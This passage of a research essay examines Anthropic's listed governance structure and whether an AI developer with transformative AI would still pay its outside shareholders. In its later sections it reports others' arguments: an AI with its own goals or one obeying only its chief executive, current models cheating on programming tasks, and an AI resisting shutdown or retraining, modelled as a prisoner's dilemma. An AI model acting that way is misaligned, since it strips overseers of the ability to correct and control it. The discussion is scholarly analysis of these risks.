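Even then, outside shareholders won't control the company, because they will elect only three of the seven directors and the trust will still elect the other four. The board will also be divided into three groups that serve three-year terms, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Someone who bought every Class A share might have to wait several annual meetings to replace even the three directors shareholders elect.

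### When employees can overrule the trust

Employees have a say through Class E, which votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees can overrule the trust together, but that neither group can do so alone.

How much this weakens the trust depends on the size of the majority required, which the summary at the top of Mowshowitz's review doesn't give. If half of the employees were enough, the founders could probably win most disputes, since employees are likely to trust Anthropic's leaders more than four outsiders. If nearly all of them had to agree, the trust would be safe except in a crisis like the one at OpenAI in 2023, when more than 90% of the staff sided with Sam Altman against the board.

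### Three decisions

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that would earn $10 billion in six months, but safety tests produce a worrying result. Executives would normally decide whether to release it, and the board could overrule them. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust couldn't order a delay, but it could replace directors who refused one. Anthropic writes in *The Long Term Benefit Trust* that it expects the trust to stay out of ordinary commercial strategy and concentrate on extreme risks like this one.

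Class A holders could do very little about a delay. Anyone with $2 million of stock could sue the directors over it, but would almost certainly lose. Everyone else could only complain or sell. The cost might be modest, since permanently losing $10 billion would reduce the value of a $1.5 trillion company by about 0.7%. Shareholders would lose far more if the delay let a rival take a lasting lead.

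A long delay that rivals don't match seems unlikely, though. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic won't slow down much on its own because it thinks most such measures work only if the whole industry adopts them.

The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four votes out of seven are enough. The trust's four directors could therefore dismiss him even if every shareholder objected. If they refused, the trust could appoint directors who were willing.

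But the founders and employees might then overrule the trust. OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023 and had to threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's could help reverse such a decision without resigning. Class A holders would have no part in this unless the founders deadlocked in a vote on the other three directors. Otherwise, Class A holders would have to hope that the founders and staff, who own a lot of stock themselves, wanted whatever was best for its price.

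Suppose a larger company offers $166 a share for Anthropic, twice the offer price. Under Delaware law, the board has to approve a merger before shareholders vote on it. Either the trust's directors or the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes, could block the bid even if every Class A holder wanted to sell. A buyer who went around the board and bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9% of the general votes.

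If the trust's directors and the founders both wanted to sell Anthropic for too little, Class A holders couldn't stop the sale either. They could ask a court to appraise their shares if the buyer paid in cash, or sue if a founder had a conflict of interest. The board could also try to license Anthropic's models to another company without a shareholder vote. Groq's former shareholders accuse its directors of making a deal like this.

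### What buyers knew

Anthropic warned buyers that holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes or the election of directors, "regardless of how they vote", according to a passage of the filing that Lichtenberg quotes. It also told them that its directors must balance "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" against its mission. Mowshowitz thought the company still played down how much it might be willing to sacrifice for safety.

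Investors still bought the shares, even though the Class N stock sold in the private placement can't vote. The public offering and the placement together raised $119.5 billion at $83 a share, according to Anthropic. The Class A shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, about 7% above the offer price.

Buyers may have thought that the founders and the trust would run the company well, or they may have disliked the terms but wanted the shares anyway. Investors in technology companies have become used to weak voting rights. According to figures that Lichtenberg cites from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

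Ritter also found that since 1980, technology companies with several share classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. This is consistent with the earlier finding by Gompers, Ishii and Metrick that companies are worth less when insiders have more votes, because new shareholders can still earn a good return if they pay less for shares with weak votes. The most promising companies may also be the ones whose founders can insist on keeping control.

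These comparisons are of little help in understanding the trust, because ordinary founders don't share power with a body like it. The closest precedent is at an ice cream company.

### Ben & Jerry's

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter examine guardians who choose their own successors and can override investors. They know of only three companies that have taken investors' money and given such guardians a mission sharply at odds with profit: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

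Critics usually worry that guardians will do too little, because investors, founders and employees with shares will all push them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much. A company can reward managers when profits rise, but it can't easily reward guardians for benefiting society, because that benefit is hard to measure. Investors also can't replace guardians who make bad decisions. Such guardians may harm both investors and their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

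Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million. To win over Ben & Jerry's, which was known for its progressive politics, Unilever agreed to give it a separate board of eleven directors. Unilever appointed two of them. The other nine were independent, chose their own successors, and were responsible for Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

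The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. According to the independent directors, Unilever gave up a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 because they objected. The arrangement broke down over sales in Israel and the territories it controls:

- In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. The company's Israeli licensee kept selling there, apparently because Israeli law doesn't let a business refuse customers on the basis of where they live.
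- On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it wouldn't renew the licence when it expired at the end of 2022. Unilever had objected. The chief executive added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", which the independent directors hadn't wanted.
- In 2022, before the licence ran out, Unilever gave the licensee everything needed to sell the ice cream permanently, both in Israel and in the territories.
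- In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a separate company.

Customers boycotted Unilever over the announcement, and several American states sold their Unilever securities. An activist investor intervened, and the independent directors fought Unilever in court. Meanwhile, Unilever's chief executive resigned and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. The sales in the settlements that the directors had wanted to end became permanent.

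Ben & Jerry's probably didn't cause all of those losses. Unilever's shares also fell sharply in January 2022 after the failure of its £50 billion bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business, a bid that many investors thought was a mistake. But even a small fraction of the losses would have been large compared with what Unilever paid for Ben & Jerry's. Fried discloses having been an expert witness in a private arbitration related to a dispute that the paper covers.

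The mission suffered partly because of how the two sides had divided their powers. The directors could announce a boycott, but Unilever still controlled the business and could work around them. Guardians who choose most of a company's directors, as Anthropic's trustees do, would be harder to work around, so they could do more for their mission but also more damage to investors.

Fried and Reiter's second example is the attempt to fire Altman, after which several of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers left to found competitors. The episode nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors, but it is less clear that it harmed the mission. The non-profit kept control of OpenAI, and nobody knows how carefully the company would have behaved under another chief executive. Fried and Reiter also have only two cases, and in one of them the guardians lasted two decades without an open conflict.

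### The kill switch

Fried and Reiter think Anthropic is much less likely to have such a crisis, mainly because of what they call a kill switch. A supermajority of stockholders can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. This gives the trustees a reason not to provoke investors, and investors can get rid of them if they do.

Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the switch has a drawback for the mission. Trustees might lose their positions for doing their job if they insisted on an expensive safety measure.

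The switch may also be too slow to prevent much of the damage. A large listed company usually needs weeks to organise a shareholder vote, but OpenAI's crisis lasted five days, and customers turned against Ben & Jerry's as soon as it made its announcement. Shareholders therefore gain more from being able to threaten to use the switch than from using it.

It is also unclear which document contains the switch and who can now use it. In a post, loops examined the charter that Anthropic adopted in September, before the listing, and found nothing that let other shareholders override the trust. The charter allowed Class T stock to become ordinary common stock only if the trust agreed. So loops concluded that the switch must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. This is compatible with the account by Fried and Reiter, who also noted that the full details weren't public.

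Anthropic created the founders' share months after Fried and Reiter published their paper. If Mowshowitz is right about the founders and employees, a way to overrule the trust survived the listing. It is unclear whether the founders' and employees' power replaced the stockholders' switch or exists alongside it. KSL reports that Anthropic also planned for the possibility that Class T stock would cease to exist or pass to someone else, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

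If the old switch survives and depends on general votes, outside shareholders can't use it without the founders, because it requires a supermajority and outsiders have at most 49.9% of those votes. If it depends on the number of shares instead, the founders' tenth might not be enough to block it, but Amazon and Google would probably have a large say because together they own 28% of the stock. In either case, an ordinary buyer of Class A shares can't count on being able to remove the trustees.

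Fried and Reiter describe Anthropic's guardians as only "partly insulated" from investors. Since the listing, it is more accurate to say the trustees are exposed to the founders and staff. This gives outside shareholders some indirect protection, because the founders and staff would also lose money if the trust did something ruinous. But it doesn't protect them from the founders. If the founders wanted to spend Anthropic's profits on a cause of their own, outside shareholders would have to rely on the trust's directors to refuse, and the trust has no duty to maximise returns.

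### Who can say no

Stokel-Walker (2026) asks in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* who gets to say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its commitment to safety. The trust is supposed to, but there are several reasons to doubt that it would.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety. Anthropic says the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, among other things, but the four at the time of the listing had made their careers in global health, national security, economics and physics. They might be excellent judges of character and still be unable to tell whether a safety test was adequate. In a dispute with the company's executives, they would depend on information from those same executives.

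The founders also have some influence over the people meant to supervise them. Daniela Amodei chairs the board and sits on the committee that learns in advance about new trustees. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle board nominations, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the seats. This exemption allows a founder to sit on that committee.

A defender of the arrangement could reply that weak trustees are safer than reckless ones and can be useful without running the company. Four directors can ask for outside evidence, delay a release or dismiss an executive who misleads them. The founders have to take that possibility seriously as long as they can't be sure the employees would support them. The founders' pledge to give away most of their wealth also makes it more believable that they would accept lower profits for safety, which reassures the public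 more than it reassures shareholders.

Even a strong trust might not make AI much safer, because it has power over only one company. Fried and Reiter point out that if guardians make their company give up a profitable but dangerous opportunity, competitors without guardians will rush to take it. Anthropic's shareholders would then have given up profit with little benefit to the public.

Others worry more that the founders answer to so few people. Four of the founders can decide any general vote for as long as they stay, and no investor can remove them from the company that holds their share.

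The trustees aren't accountable to shareholders either. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, and its trustees will still choose their own successors. People who buy shares now and hold them for decades will have to rely on trustees who haven't been appointed yet.

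## Whether a firm with transformative AI would still pay its shareholders

Outside shareholders of AI developers have few votes and weak legal rights, so their returns depend largely on whether the people in charge want to pay them. Those people would have less reason to pay if transformative AI meant they no longer needed outsiders.

### Why investors usually get their money back

Once investors have handed over their money, they have little else to offer a company, so its managers have little obvious reason to pay them back. In *A Survey of Corporate Governance*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked why managers usually do. One reason is that a company with a good record can raise money again. Staff, suppliers and customers also notice how a company treats its investors, and an engineer won't accept shares as pay from a company that cheats its shareholders. But Shleifer and Vishny think the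 main reason is that investors get legal rights in exchange for their money. They add that some investors give little thought to repayment because they expect the share price to rise quickly.

Government debt is a good test of how well reputation alone can secure payment, because creditors have little legal power over a country that won't pay. Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, explained repayment by the country's need to borrow again. A country that borrows when its crops fail repays after a good harvest because it will want another loan when they next fail. That need doesn't protect lenders against a government that plans to borrow for a few years and then never again. Such a government will stop paying as soon as it owes more than lenders are still willing to advance. Eaton and Gersovitz added that fast-growing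 countries may have less reason to repay because they may not need to borrow again, and a developer with transformative AI would be growing faster than any country ever has.

Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, argued that reputation can't support lending, even to a country whose crops will fail again. Suppose the country owes $10 billion after a good harvest. Instead of repaying its lenders, it could put that money in a foreign bank and draw on it after the next bad harvest. It would be as well protected as before and would own the savings. Bulow and Rogoff proved that a country borrowing on its reputation always reaches a point where it does better by switching to savings. Lenders who foresee this will lend only as much as they can recover through direct penalties, such as seizing the country's assets abroad or obstructing its trade.

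A developer could likewise keep the profits it would have paid out as dividends this year and use them to pay for its next data centre, without raising the money from investors.

In *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt*, Cole and Kehoe (1997) accepted that a country's reputation among lenders isn't enough to support its borrowing, but argued that a country that cheats its lenders may also lose the trust of others it deals with, such as workers. In their model, the fear of losing that trust can support large debts without any legal penalty, provided that the other relationship stays valuable forever. If its value eventually fades, it can't support any lending. An AI developer's relationship with its engineers is valuable now, but that value would fade if AI took over their work.

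### A simple model of the decision

The following model is only an illustration. A firm has promised outside shareholders an amount d every year. It keeps paying if

d ≤ b + r·q·L

- b is the yearly benefit of keeping investors' trust, such as cheaper capital and loyal staff.
- q is the chance that a court or some other body punishes the firm for stopping.
- L is what the firm then loses.
- r is the discount rate.

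If the firm stops paying its shareholders, it saves d every year forever, which is worth d/r today. It also gives up b every year, worth b/r today, and faces an expected penalty of q·L. It keeps its promise if d/r is no greater than b/r + q·L. Multiplying both sides by r gives the formula d ≤ b + r·q·L.

With a discount rate of 10% and amounts in billions of dollars:

| | d | b | q | L | b + r·q·L | Does it pay? |
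|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that still needs investors | 10 | 8 | 0.5 | 100 | 13 | Yes |
| Firm with transformative AI, unreliable enforcement | 200 | 1 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 101 | No |
| Firm with transformative AI, certain enforcement | 200 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 201 | Yes |

In every row, the penalty is the full value of the payments that shareholders would lose, d/r. The firm then pays only if q, the probability that the courts make it pay, is at least 1 − b/d. This threshold is 20% for the firm that still needs investors and 99.5% for the firm with transformative AI, which no longer needs them.

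Heavier penalties could make up for unreliable courts. If the firm stood to lose $4 trillion instead of $2 trillion, a 50% chance of punishment would be enough to deter it. But courts usually award shareholders what they lost, not twice as much.

The model underestimates people's willingness to keep their word for its own sake, and it overestimates the law's power to make a firm pay. It assumes that the firm has promised a fixed sum, but shareholders have no such promise, and courts almost never order a dividend. If a board openly keeps the money to expand the business, q is close to zero, so the firm pays only if d is no greater than b. Even the firm in the first row would then stop paying.

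Investors who expect this may refuse to invest at all. If everyone knew that a firm would stop needing investors in 2040, nobody would buy new shares from it in 2039. The firm would then gain nothing by keeping investors' trust in 2039, so nobody would buy in 2038 either, and so on back to the present. Shleifer and Vishny describe this as a weakness of any theory that relies on reputation alone.

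Real markets don't unravel like that, partly because nobody knows when, or whether, a firm will stop needing investors. Investors who think it might can just pay less for its shares. For AI shares, though, the discount could be very large. A share in the hypothetical developer that pays $1 a year for ten years and $30 a year afterwards is worth $122 if the firm keeps paying. It would be worth about $6 if buyers were sure that the payments would stop after ten years.

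### What the firm would still need

AI developers are still far from being able to do without investors. Anthropic has promised its suppliers far more money than it raised in November, so losing investors' trust would badly hurt the company. Transformative AI would make a developer less dependent on investors once its revenue covered everything it wanted to build. It would also weaken employees' leverage, which OpenAI's staff used in 2023 to get Sam Altman reinstated.

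The need for chips, electricity and land would probably last longer, because even a very capable AI has to run on hardware, and other companies own most of the factories and power stations. But a power company whose bills are paid has no reason to cut off the developer because shareholders haven't received a dividend. The developer's dependence on suppliers helps shareholders mainly when the supplier is also a shareholder. Amazon and Google, which both own large stakes in Anthropic, would want dividends, but they might settle for better contracts for themselves.

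The state is probably the most important check. When a government defaults, most of what it owns is inside its own borders, where foreign creditors can't reach it. A company's bank accounts, offices and data centres are all in some country's territory, where a court can order them seized and the police can enforce the order. This is the best reason to expect a developer to treat its shareholders better than a defaulting government treats its creditors.

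Enforcing shareholders' rights depends on the state remaining stronger than the company and wanting to help shareholders. A government has some reason to help, since it taxes dividends and many voters' pensions are invested in shares, though it might prefer to take the profits itself. And if the army and much of the economy ran on one company's AI, ministers might hesitate to let a court seize the company's computers.

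Competition between developers could also give a company reason to treat its shareholders well. If several developers had equally good AI and still needed money to expand, investors would favour the one that treated them best. But competition also pushes down prices, which would leave less profit to pay out. Shleifer and Vishny point out that competition limits how much managers can take but doesn't stop them from keeping the return on money investors have already put in. A company that had left its rivals behind would therefore have the most money to pay shareholders but the least need to pay them.

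### Quiet ways of not paying

A company is unlikely to announce that it will never pay its shareholders. Such an announcement would provoke lawsuits and probably attract government attention, and the company can get much the same result without one.

The easiest way for a firm to avoid paying its shareholders is to keep reinvesting its profits. In the mid-1980s, large American oil companies spent roughly $20 a barrel looking for new oil when they could have bought proven reserves for about $6 or given the money to shareholders. Shleifer and Vishny cite this as a case of managers putting the company's growth ahead of shareholders' returns. They also cite a study that found share prices often rose after executives died suddenly. The biggest rises were at some large conglomerates whose founders had expanded them aggressively and returned little to investors.

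Shareholders should want some reinvestment, which makes wasteful reinvestment hard to prove. An oil company's shareholders could at least compare $20 with $6. A research programme that might produce the next generation of AI has no market price to check, so a developer's board could keep giving reasons to postpone a dividend.

A controller can also move money to himself. *Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) describes how controlling shareholders do this legally, even in rich countries. A French family that controlled the company SARL Peronnet set up a second company that it alone owned. The second company borrowed money, built a warehouse and leased it to SARL Peronnet, whose rent repaid the loan. A minority shareholder sued, arguing that SARL Peronnet could have built the warehouse itself. The court sided with the family because the deal had a genuine business purpose, and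 it didn't ask whether the rent was fair.

The same arrangement could plausibly involve a data centre. Johnson and colleagues say an American court would be more suspicious and would want evidence that the terms resembled those of a deal between strangers. But they note that American courts protect managers who build empires, as long as the managers' benefit isn't financial.

A controller can also take value from other shareholders by having the company sell him new shares for less than they are worth. Suppose a company is worth $10 trillion and its controller owns 46%. It sells him new shares equal to a quarter of those that exist, at half the current value per share. He pays $1.25 trillion, so the company is now worth $11.25 trillion, but each old share has lost a tenth of its value. The other shareholders have lost $540 billion, which the controller has gained. This is much easier to challenge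 than endless reinvestment, because a court can see both the price and who benefited.

Shareholders might also accept a bad settlement. In *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff observe that few governments have repudiated their debts entirely, but many have bargained for lower payments. If shareholders had a claim worth $2 trillion and an even chance of enforcing it, an offer of $1 trillion would be hard to refuse, especially if a lawsuit could take ten years.

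### Who would give the AI its instructions

The model assumes that courts and police still matter. *On Owning Galaxies*, an online essay, rejects that assumption. Its title is a mocking reference to the idea that OpenAI shareholders will one day be able to exchange their shares for galaxies. The essay is about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), a stronger assumption than transformative AI.

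Its argument is that property depends on power. The Aztecs had gold, and the Spanish took it because they were stronger. A share is an entry in a database, and it is worth something only while someone is able and willing to enforce it. The essay goes through three possibilities:

- If the AI has goals of its own, it has no reason to give anything to shareholders.
- If it obeys the chief executive, he has no reason to step down when the board produces a document saying that he must.
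- If it cares about everyone, it has no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth happened to exist when it arrived.

The last possibility is the most uncomfortable for investors, because AI safety would have succeeded and they might still get no special return for funding it.

Scott Alexander, one of the writers the essay criticises, agreed that property rights might not survive but saw a strong possibility, which the essay leaves out, that future AI will follow a written specification, or spec, as developers already train their models to do. He expects future specs to require AI to serve its users, obey the law and defer to some sort of corporate board. Such an AI would work within the existing rules without having to judge who deserves to own what, and money could keep its value simply because nobody had abolished it.

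A chief executive who wanted the AI to obey only him would have to change the spec without the alignment team, the shareholders or the government stopping him. Alexander compares this to a hospital boss trying to get the staff to poison patients he dislikes. Many skilled people would have to cooperate for months, and any of them could report the plan. Altman would risk prison when he could become a trillionaire without it. Alexander also doubts that Altman has that much control over his staff, since members of earlier alignment teams criticised him, quit and founded competitors.

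Other readers thought this was too optimistic. One pointed out that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to the right posts, and that a chief executive can do the same. Another asked what would happen if the whole company, not just its chief executive, decided to use the AI against everyone else. Several doubted that developers can make a superintelligence follow a spec at all, because current models sometimes cheat on programming tasks.

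The most important objection for shareholders came from a commenter, who argued that executives and engineers would decide what the AI does, and that most shareholders would have no direct way to influence them during the period that mattered. Property rights would then survive only if those insiders allowed it. Alexander lists shareholders among those who would object to a change in the spec, but at today's developers most of them could do little more than object. At Anthropic, for example, the trust and the founders could outvote them.

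The insiders might still divide the gains according to shareholdings, simply because the list of shareholders already exists and gives them a rule they can agree on. Another commenter thought that people who had just taken control of the world would more naturally divide it equally among themselves than give most of it to shareholders they didn't know.

Alexander's scenario seems plausible for the years in which AI is transformative but still controllable. It would protect shareholders from theft but wouldn't guarantee them a dividend, because the law lets a board keep the profits for as long as it likes, and a law-abiding AI could help it do so.

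Investors might also struggle to prove that they own their shares if AI can fake any document or video and break into any database. *Keeping Capital is the Challenge*, a forum post, argues that capital will be worth more after AI takes over most work, but only to people who can still prove what they own. Banks and courts have strong reasons to keep ownership records reliable, and the post argues that trustworthy institutions could do so even if digital records became easy to forge.

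### Whether AI would have reason to respect property

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom the essay also criticizes, has argued that people shouldn't rely on AI being kind to them. He expects AI to outcompete humans at nearly all work, so what people own will depend on whether today's laws and contracts survive. He thinks those laws and contracts are more likely to survive if AIs also benefit from them.

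Patel expects thousands of companies to become mixtures of human and AI workers, rather than one superintelligence deciding everyone's fate. Humans would start with a lot of bargaining power because they own the computers, factories and power stations. An AI could in theory build its own civilisation in the desert, but it would grow faster by leasing what humans already own. AIs that left the legal system would fall behind those that stayed, provided the rules weren't too burdensome.

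Patel compares the result to the way workers support retired people. An American with a six-figure income gives roughly a fifth of it to the old because paying tax is easier than living outside the law, rather than out of affection. The comparison is imperfect because workers expect to be old one day and retired people vote in large numbers, whereas an AI will never become a human shareholder. A critic of Patel also observed that groups that lose economic power, such as the European aristocracy, rarely keep political power for long.

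Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), make a more formal case for giving AIs a stake in the law. They start from the fact that an AI is its developer's property. If its goals only partly match the developer's, the developer will want to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI will want to prevent this because it otherwise can't achieve its goals. Each side then has reason to disable the other first.

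This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which both sides do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. In these invented payoffs, the humans' result comes first:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI doesn't attack, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. Humans do better by attacking in both cases, and so does the AI, so both attack and each gets 1.

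Humans and an AI can't escape conflict by signing a peace treaty, because if one side broke it, the other might not be around to sue. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help much either, since it already expects to be switched off. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI might then agree to develop a cancer drug in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and together the deals would make peace far more valuable.

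Suppose trade adds 4 to each side's payoff in the table when both keep the peace. Each then gets 7 by staying peaceful and 5 by attacking a peaceful partner. With these numbers, trade makes peace possible but not certain, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first.

Trade also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think human labor will be worth buying for longer than most people expect, even if AI becomes better at everything, because an AI's time may be too valuable to spend on lesser tasks. *Keeping Capital is the Challenge* replies that those tasks might eventually pay less than it costs to feed a person. That possibility is another reason to own capital, which AIs would presumably still want to rent.

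Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs with property of their own would hesitate to rob humans, even if it were easy, because once seizing property becomes normal, everyone fears being next. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories (Filan 2026, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*). *On Owning Galaxies* anticipates this argument and answers that AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours. That would be easy if human and AI property were clearly separate, but much harder if the two had been mixed in the same companies and contracts for years.

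Giving AIs such rights would cost shareholders some of their profit. At present a developer owns everything its AI produces. Under Assadi's proposal, the developer would have to persuade the AI to give up some of its wages to cover the cost of training and running it. Suppose shareholders' claims have a 60% chance of surviving if AIs have no rights and a 90% chance if they do, and that AIs with rights keep 30% of what they earn. Shareholders could then expect 63% of the original profit, barely more than the 60% they could expect if AIs had no rights. If AIs kept 40%, shareholders would be worse off, at 54%. Their holdings might also matter less over time. A reader of a forum post about *AI Rights for Human Safety* asked whether capable AIs with property rights wouldn't soon own everything.

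Patel, Assadi, and Salib and Goldstein all want to keep AIs inside the legal system. That doesn't deal with a human controller who prefers to keep the money rather than pay shareholders, because he can use his votes to do so legally.

### What past defaults and seizures can show

Investors have often lost their money when nobody could make the other side pay. At the end of 1935, Latin American borrowers had stopped paying interest on 77% of the dollar loans that Americans still held, including 24% for Argentina and 100% for Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. Eaton and Gersovitz, who reproduce these figures, add that the United States had by then given up using force to collect such debts.

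In the 1990s, the Russian government sold factories for about $100 per employee, when Western manufacturers were worth about $100,000 per employee. Even after allowing for living standards a tenth as high as in the West, that is a discount of 99%. Shleifer and Vishny attribute the discount partly to managers who diverted profits and assets to themselves, and partly to bad management, taxes and the risk of government seizure. They treat 99% as an upper limit on the share of a firm's value that managers can cost investors who have almost no protection.

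But most of the Latin American borrowers stopped paying during the Great Depression, when they were short of money. A developer with transformative AI would stop because it had so much money that it no longer needed anyone's approval. The Latin American defaults therefore don't show how such a developer would behave. The closest support is Eaton and Gersovitz's theoretical point about countries that outgrow their need for loans.

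The evidence on reputation is also mixed. Bulow and Rogoff cite historical studies in which poor countries' access to credit didn't seem to depend on whether they had repaid earlier loans. That suggests investors forgive easily, so a borrower loses less by breaking a promise. But countries typically had to settle old defaults before they could get new loans, so creditors had some power as long as the borrower wanted to borrow again.

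The Aztec example is even less like the case of an AI developer, because Spain and the Aztecs had no common courts and neither had promised the other anything. It shows that a much stronger party can take what it wants, but not that a company would do this to its own shareholders while its executives live under American law and many of its staff own shares. The comparison becomes relevant only if the company, or its AI, no longer has to obey that law.

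## Ways to bind an AI developer to its shareholders

Courts rarely make a company pay dividends, mainly because companies rarely promise any. A developer could promise them in its charter while it still needs investors. It could also sell shares to so many powerful people that cheating them would be dangerous, or let outsiders check that its leaders haven't secretly taken control of its AI. Some of these protections would hold up better than others once the developer no longer needed investors' money.

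### Open global investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes letting almost anyone in the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate these companies and could block unsafe products. But it would promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares. The plan therefore protects shareholders mainly from governments rather than from the people who run the companies.

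Bostrom gives three reasons for the plan. First, property law already exists, and people may trust it more than an institution invented for AGI. Second, politicians, pension funds and wealthy families who owned shares would have a financial reason to oppose a seizure, and rival countries could share in the profits instead of racing or resorting to sabotage. Third, the companies and their investors would accept the plan more readily than nationalisation, which matters if AGI is coming soon.

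In June 2025 Bostrom thought the world already roughly followed this model, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private. SpaceX and Anthropic have since gone public, which has let far more people share in the profits but given them few of the votes.

Bostrom's model could still leave a company with a controller whom nobody can remove. In his example, a company has three share classes with one, ten and 1,000 votes per share. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the ten-vote shares might go only to citizens of countries that accept certain rules on AI, and the 1,000-vote shares to founders and other key parties. If 1% of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, that 1% would carry 91% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely too, but a company could follow the rest of the plan without doing so.

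Wide ownership would help shareholders even after a developer stopped needing investors, because legislators might change the law if millions of pensions depended on the developer and it never paid a dividend. This would work only if the government could make the developer obey.

#### Making seizure costly

Bostrom also suggests ways to discourage the host government from breaking its promises. The company could put data centres and copies of its models in several countries, hold some of its intellectual property through foreign companies, and seek protection in treaties.

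A more drastic device is a remote switch. Each of M countries would hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while they received signed messages from at least N of those countries. Stopping the data centres would take M − N + 1 countries. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, for example, six countries would have to withhold theirs. No country could stop the company alone, but six could if the host government seized it.

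The American government would probably object to letting other countries switch off AI that its own army relied on. Countries with keys could also demand favours, and models stored in more places would be easier to steal. Using the switch would hurt shareholders too, because a company with no working data centres earns nothing. The threat of using it wouldn't put pressure on a controller to pay dividends unless the countries with keys cared whether he paid them. He might also have built new data centres without the switch by then.

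#### Objections to the plan

A company that answers to investors may rush a dangerous product to market. Bostrom replies that either the company or the government could stop such a product, whereas in a government project only the government could. But both might want to release it, since the government taxes the profits. Bostrom acknowledges that if there were several developers, one that held back might lose the business to another. People who owned shares in all the developers would have less reason to want a race, though they might not have the votes to stop one.

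Another objection is that people without savings can't buy shares. Bostrom compares the plan with an American government project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. The coefficient for share ownership worldwide is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, and by nobody else would be more unequal, with a coefficient of 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Governments and charities could also buy shares on behalf of the poor, and taxes would spread some of the profits.

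This comparison assumes that people would own AI developers as widely as they own other companies. Founders, staff and early investors hold large stakes in today's developers, so the real figure may be higher than 0.92. An American project could also share its profits with other countries if Congress chose to.

Some critics dislike protecting the fortunes of founders and early investors who, in their view, made AI more dangerous. Bostrom answered that these people invested under the existing rules, and that governments could still tax the biggest winners more, for example with an extra 10% tax on incomes above $1 trillion.

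The plan's greatest weakness is that it depends on the host government. Congress can repeal a promise made by an earlier Congress, and the Pentagon moved against Anthropic within days of a disagreement. Bostrom points out that the government usually respects property rights, but that AI developers may be easier targets than weapons makers. Weapons makers protect themselves by putting factories in many politicians' districts. AI developers employ few people and may take the blame for job losses, so they would need many shareholders to defend them instead.

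### Promises that a court can enforce

Companies can make shareholders more definite promises than the law requires, and private investors often insist on them.

*Preferred shares.* Start-ups usually sell investors shares that pay out before common stock, as Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. Suppose an investor pays $100 million for 10% of a start-up and can choose between getting its $100 million back first and taking 10% of the proceeds. If the company sells for $500 million, the investor takes $100 million instead of $50 million. If it sells for $5 billion, the investor takes $500 million. Preferred shares protect investors when a company disappoints, but do little for those waiting for a dividend from a hugely successful company that isn't for sale.

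*Payout rules.* A charter could require the company to pay shareholders a set part of its income. Like the Windfall Clause, this would be a promise made before the profits were large enough to tempt anyone to break it. The size of the payout would depend heavily on how the charter measures income. Suppose a developer has revenue of $400 billion, running costs of $180 billion and research costs of $100 billion. It also spends $150 billion on new data centres, but its accounts spread that cost over five years, so only $30 billion counts against this year's profit. Its profit is $90 billion, but its free cash flow is minus $30 billion.

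| Rule | Payout | Payout if the company doubles its research spending |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of free cash flow | Nothing | Nothing |
| 30% of profit | $27 billion | Nothing |
| 5% of revenue | $20 billion | $20 billion |

A controller can avoid the first two rules by spending more. The revenue rule is much harder to avoid, but it requires the company to pay even in a year when it loses money. Any of these rules would slow the company's growth, which might cost shareholders more than they gained while the company was still small.

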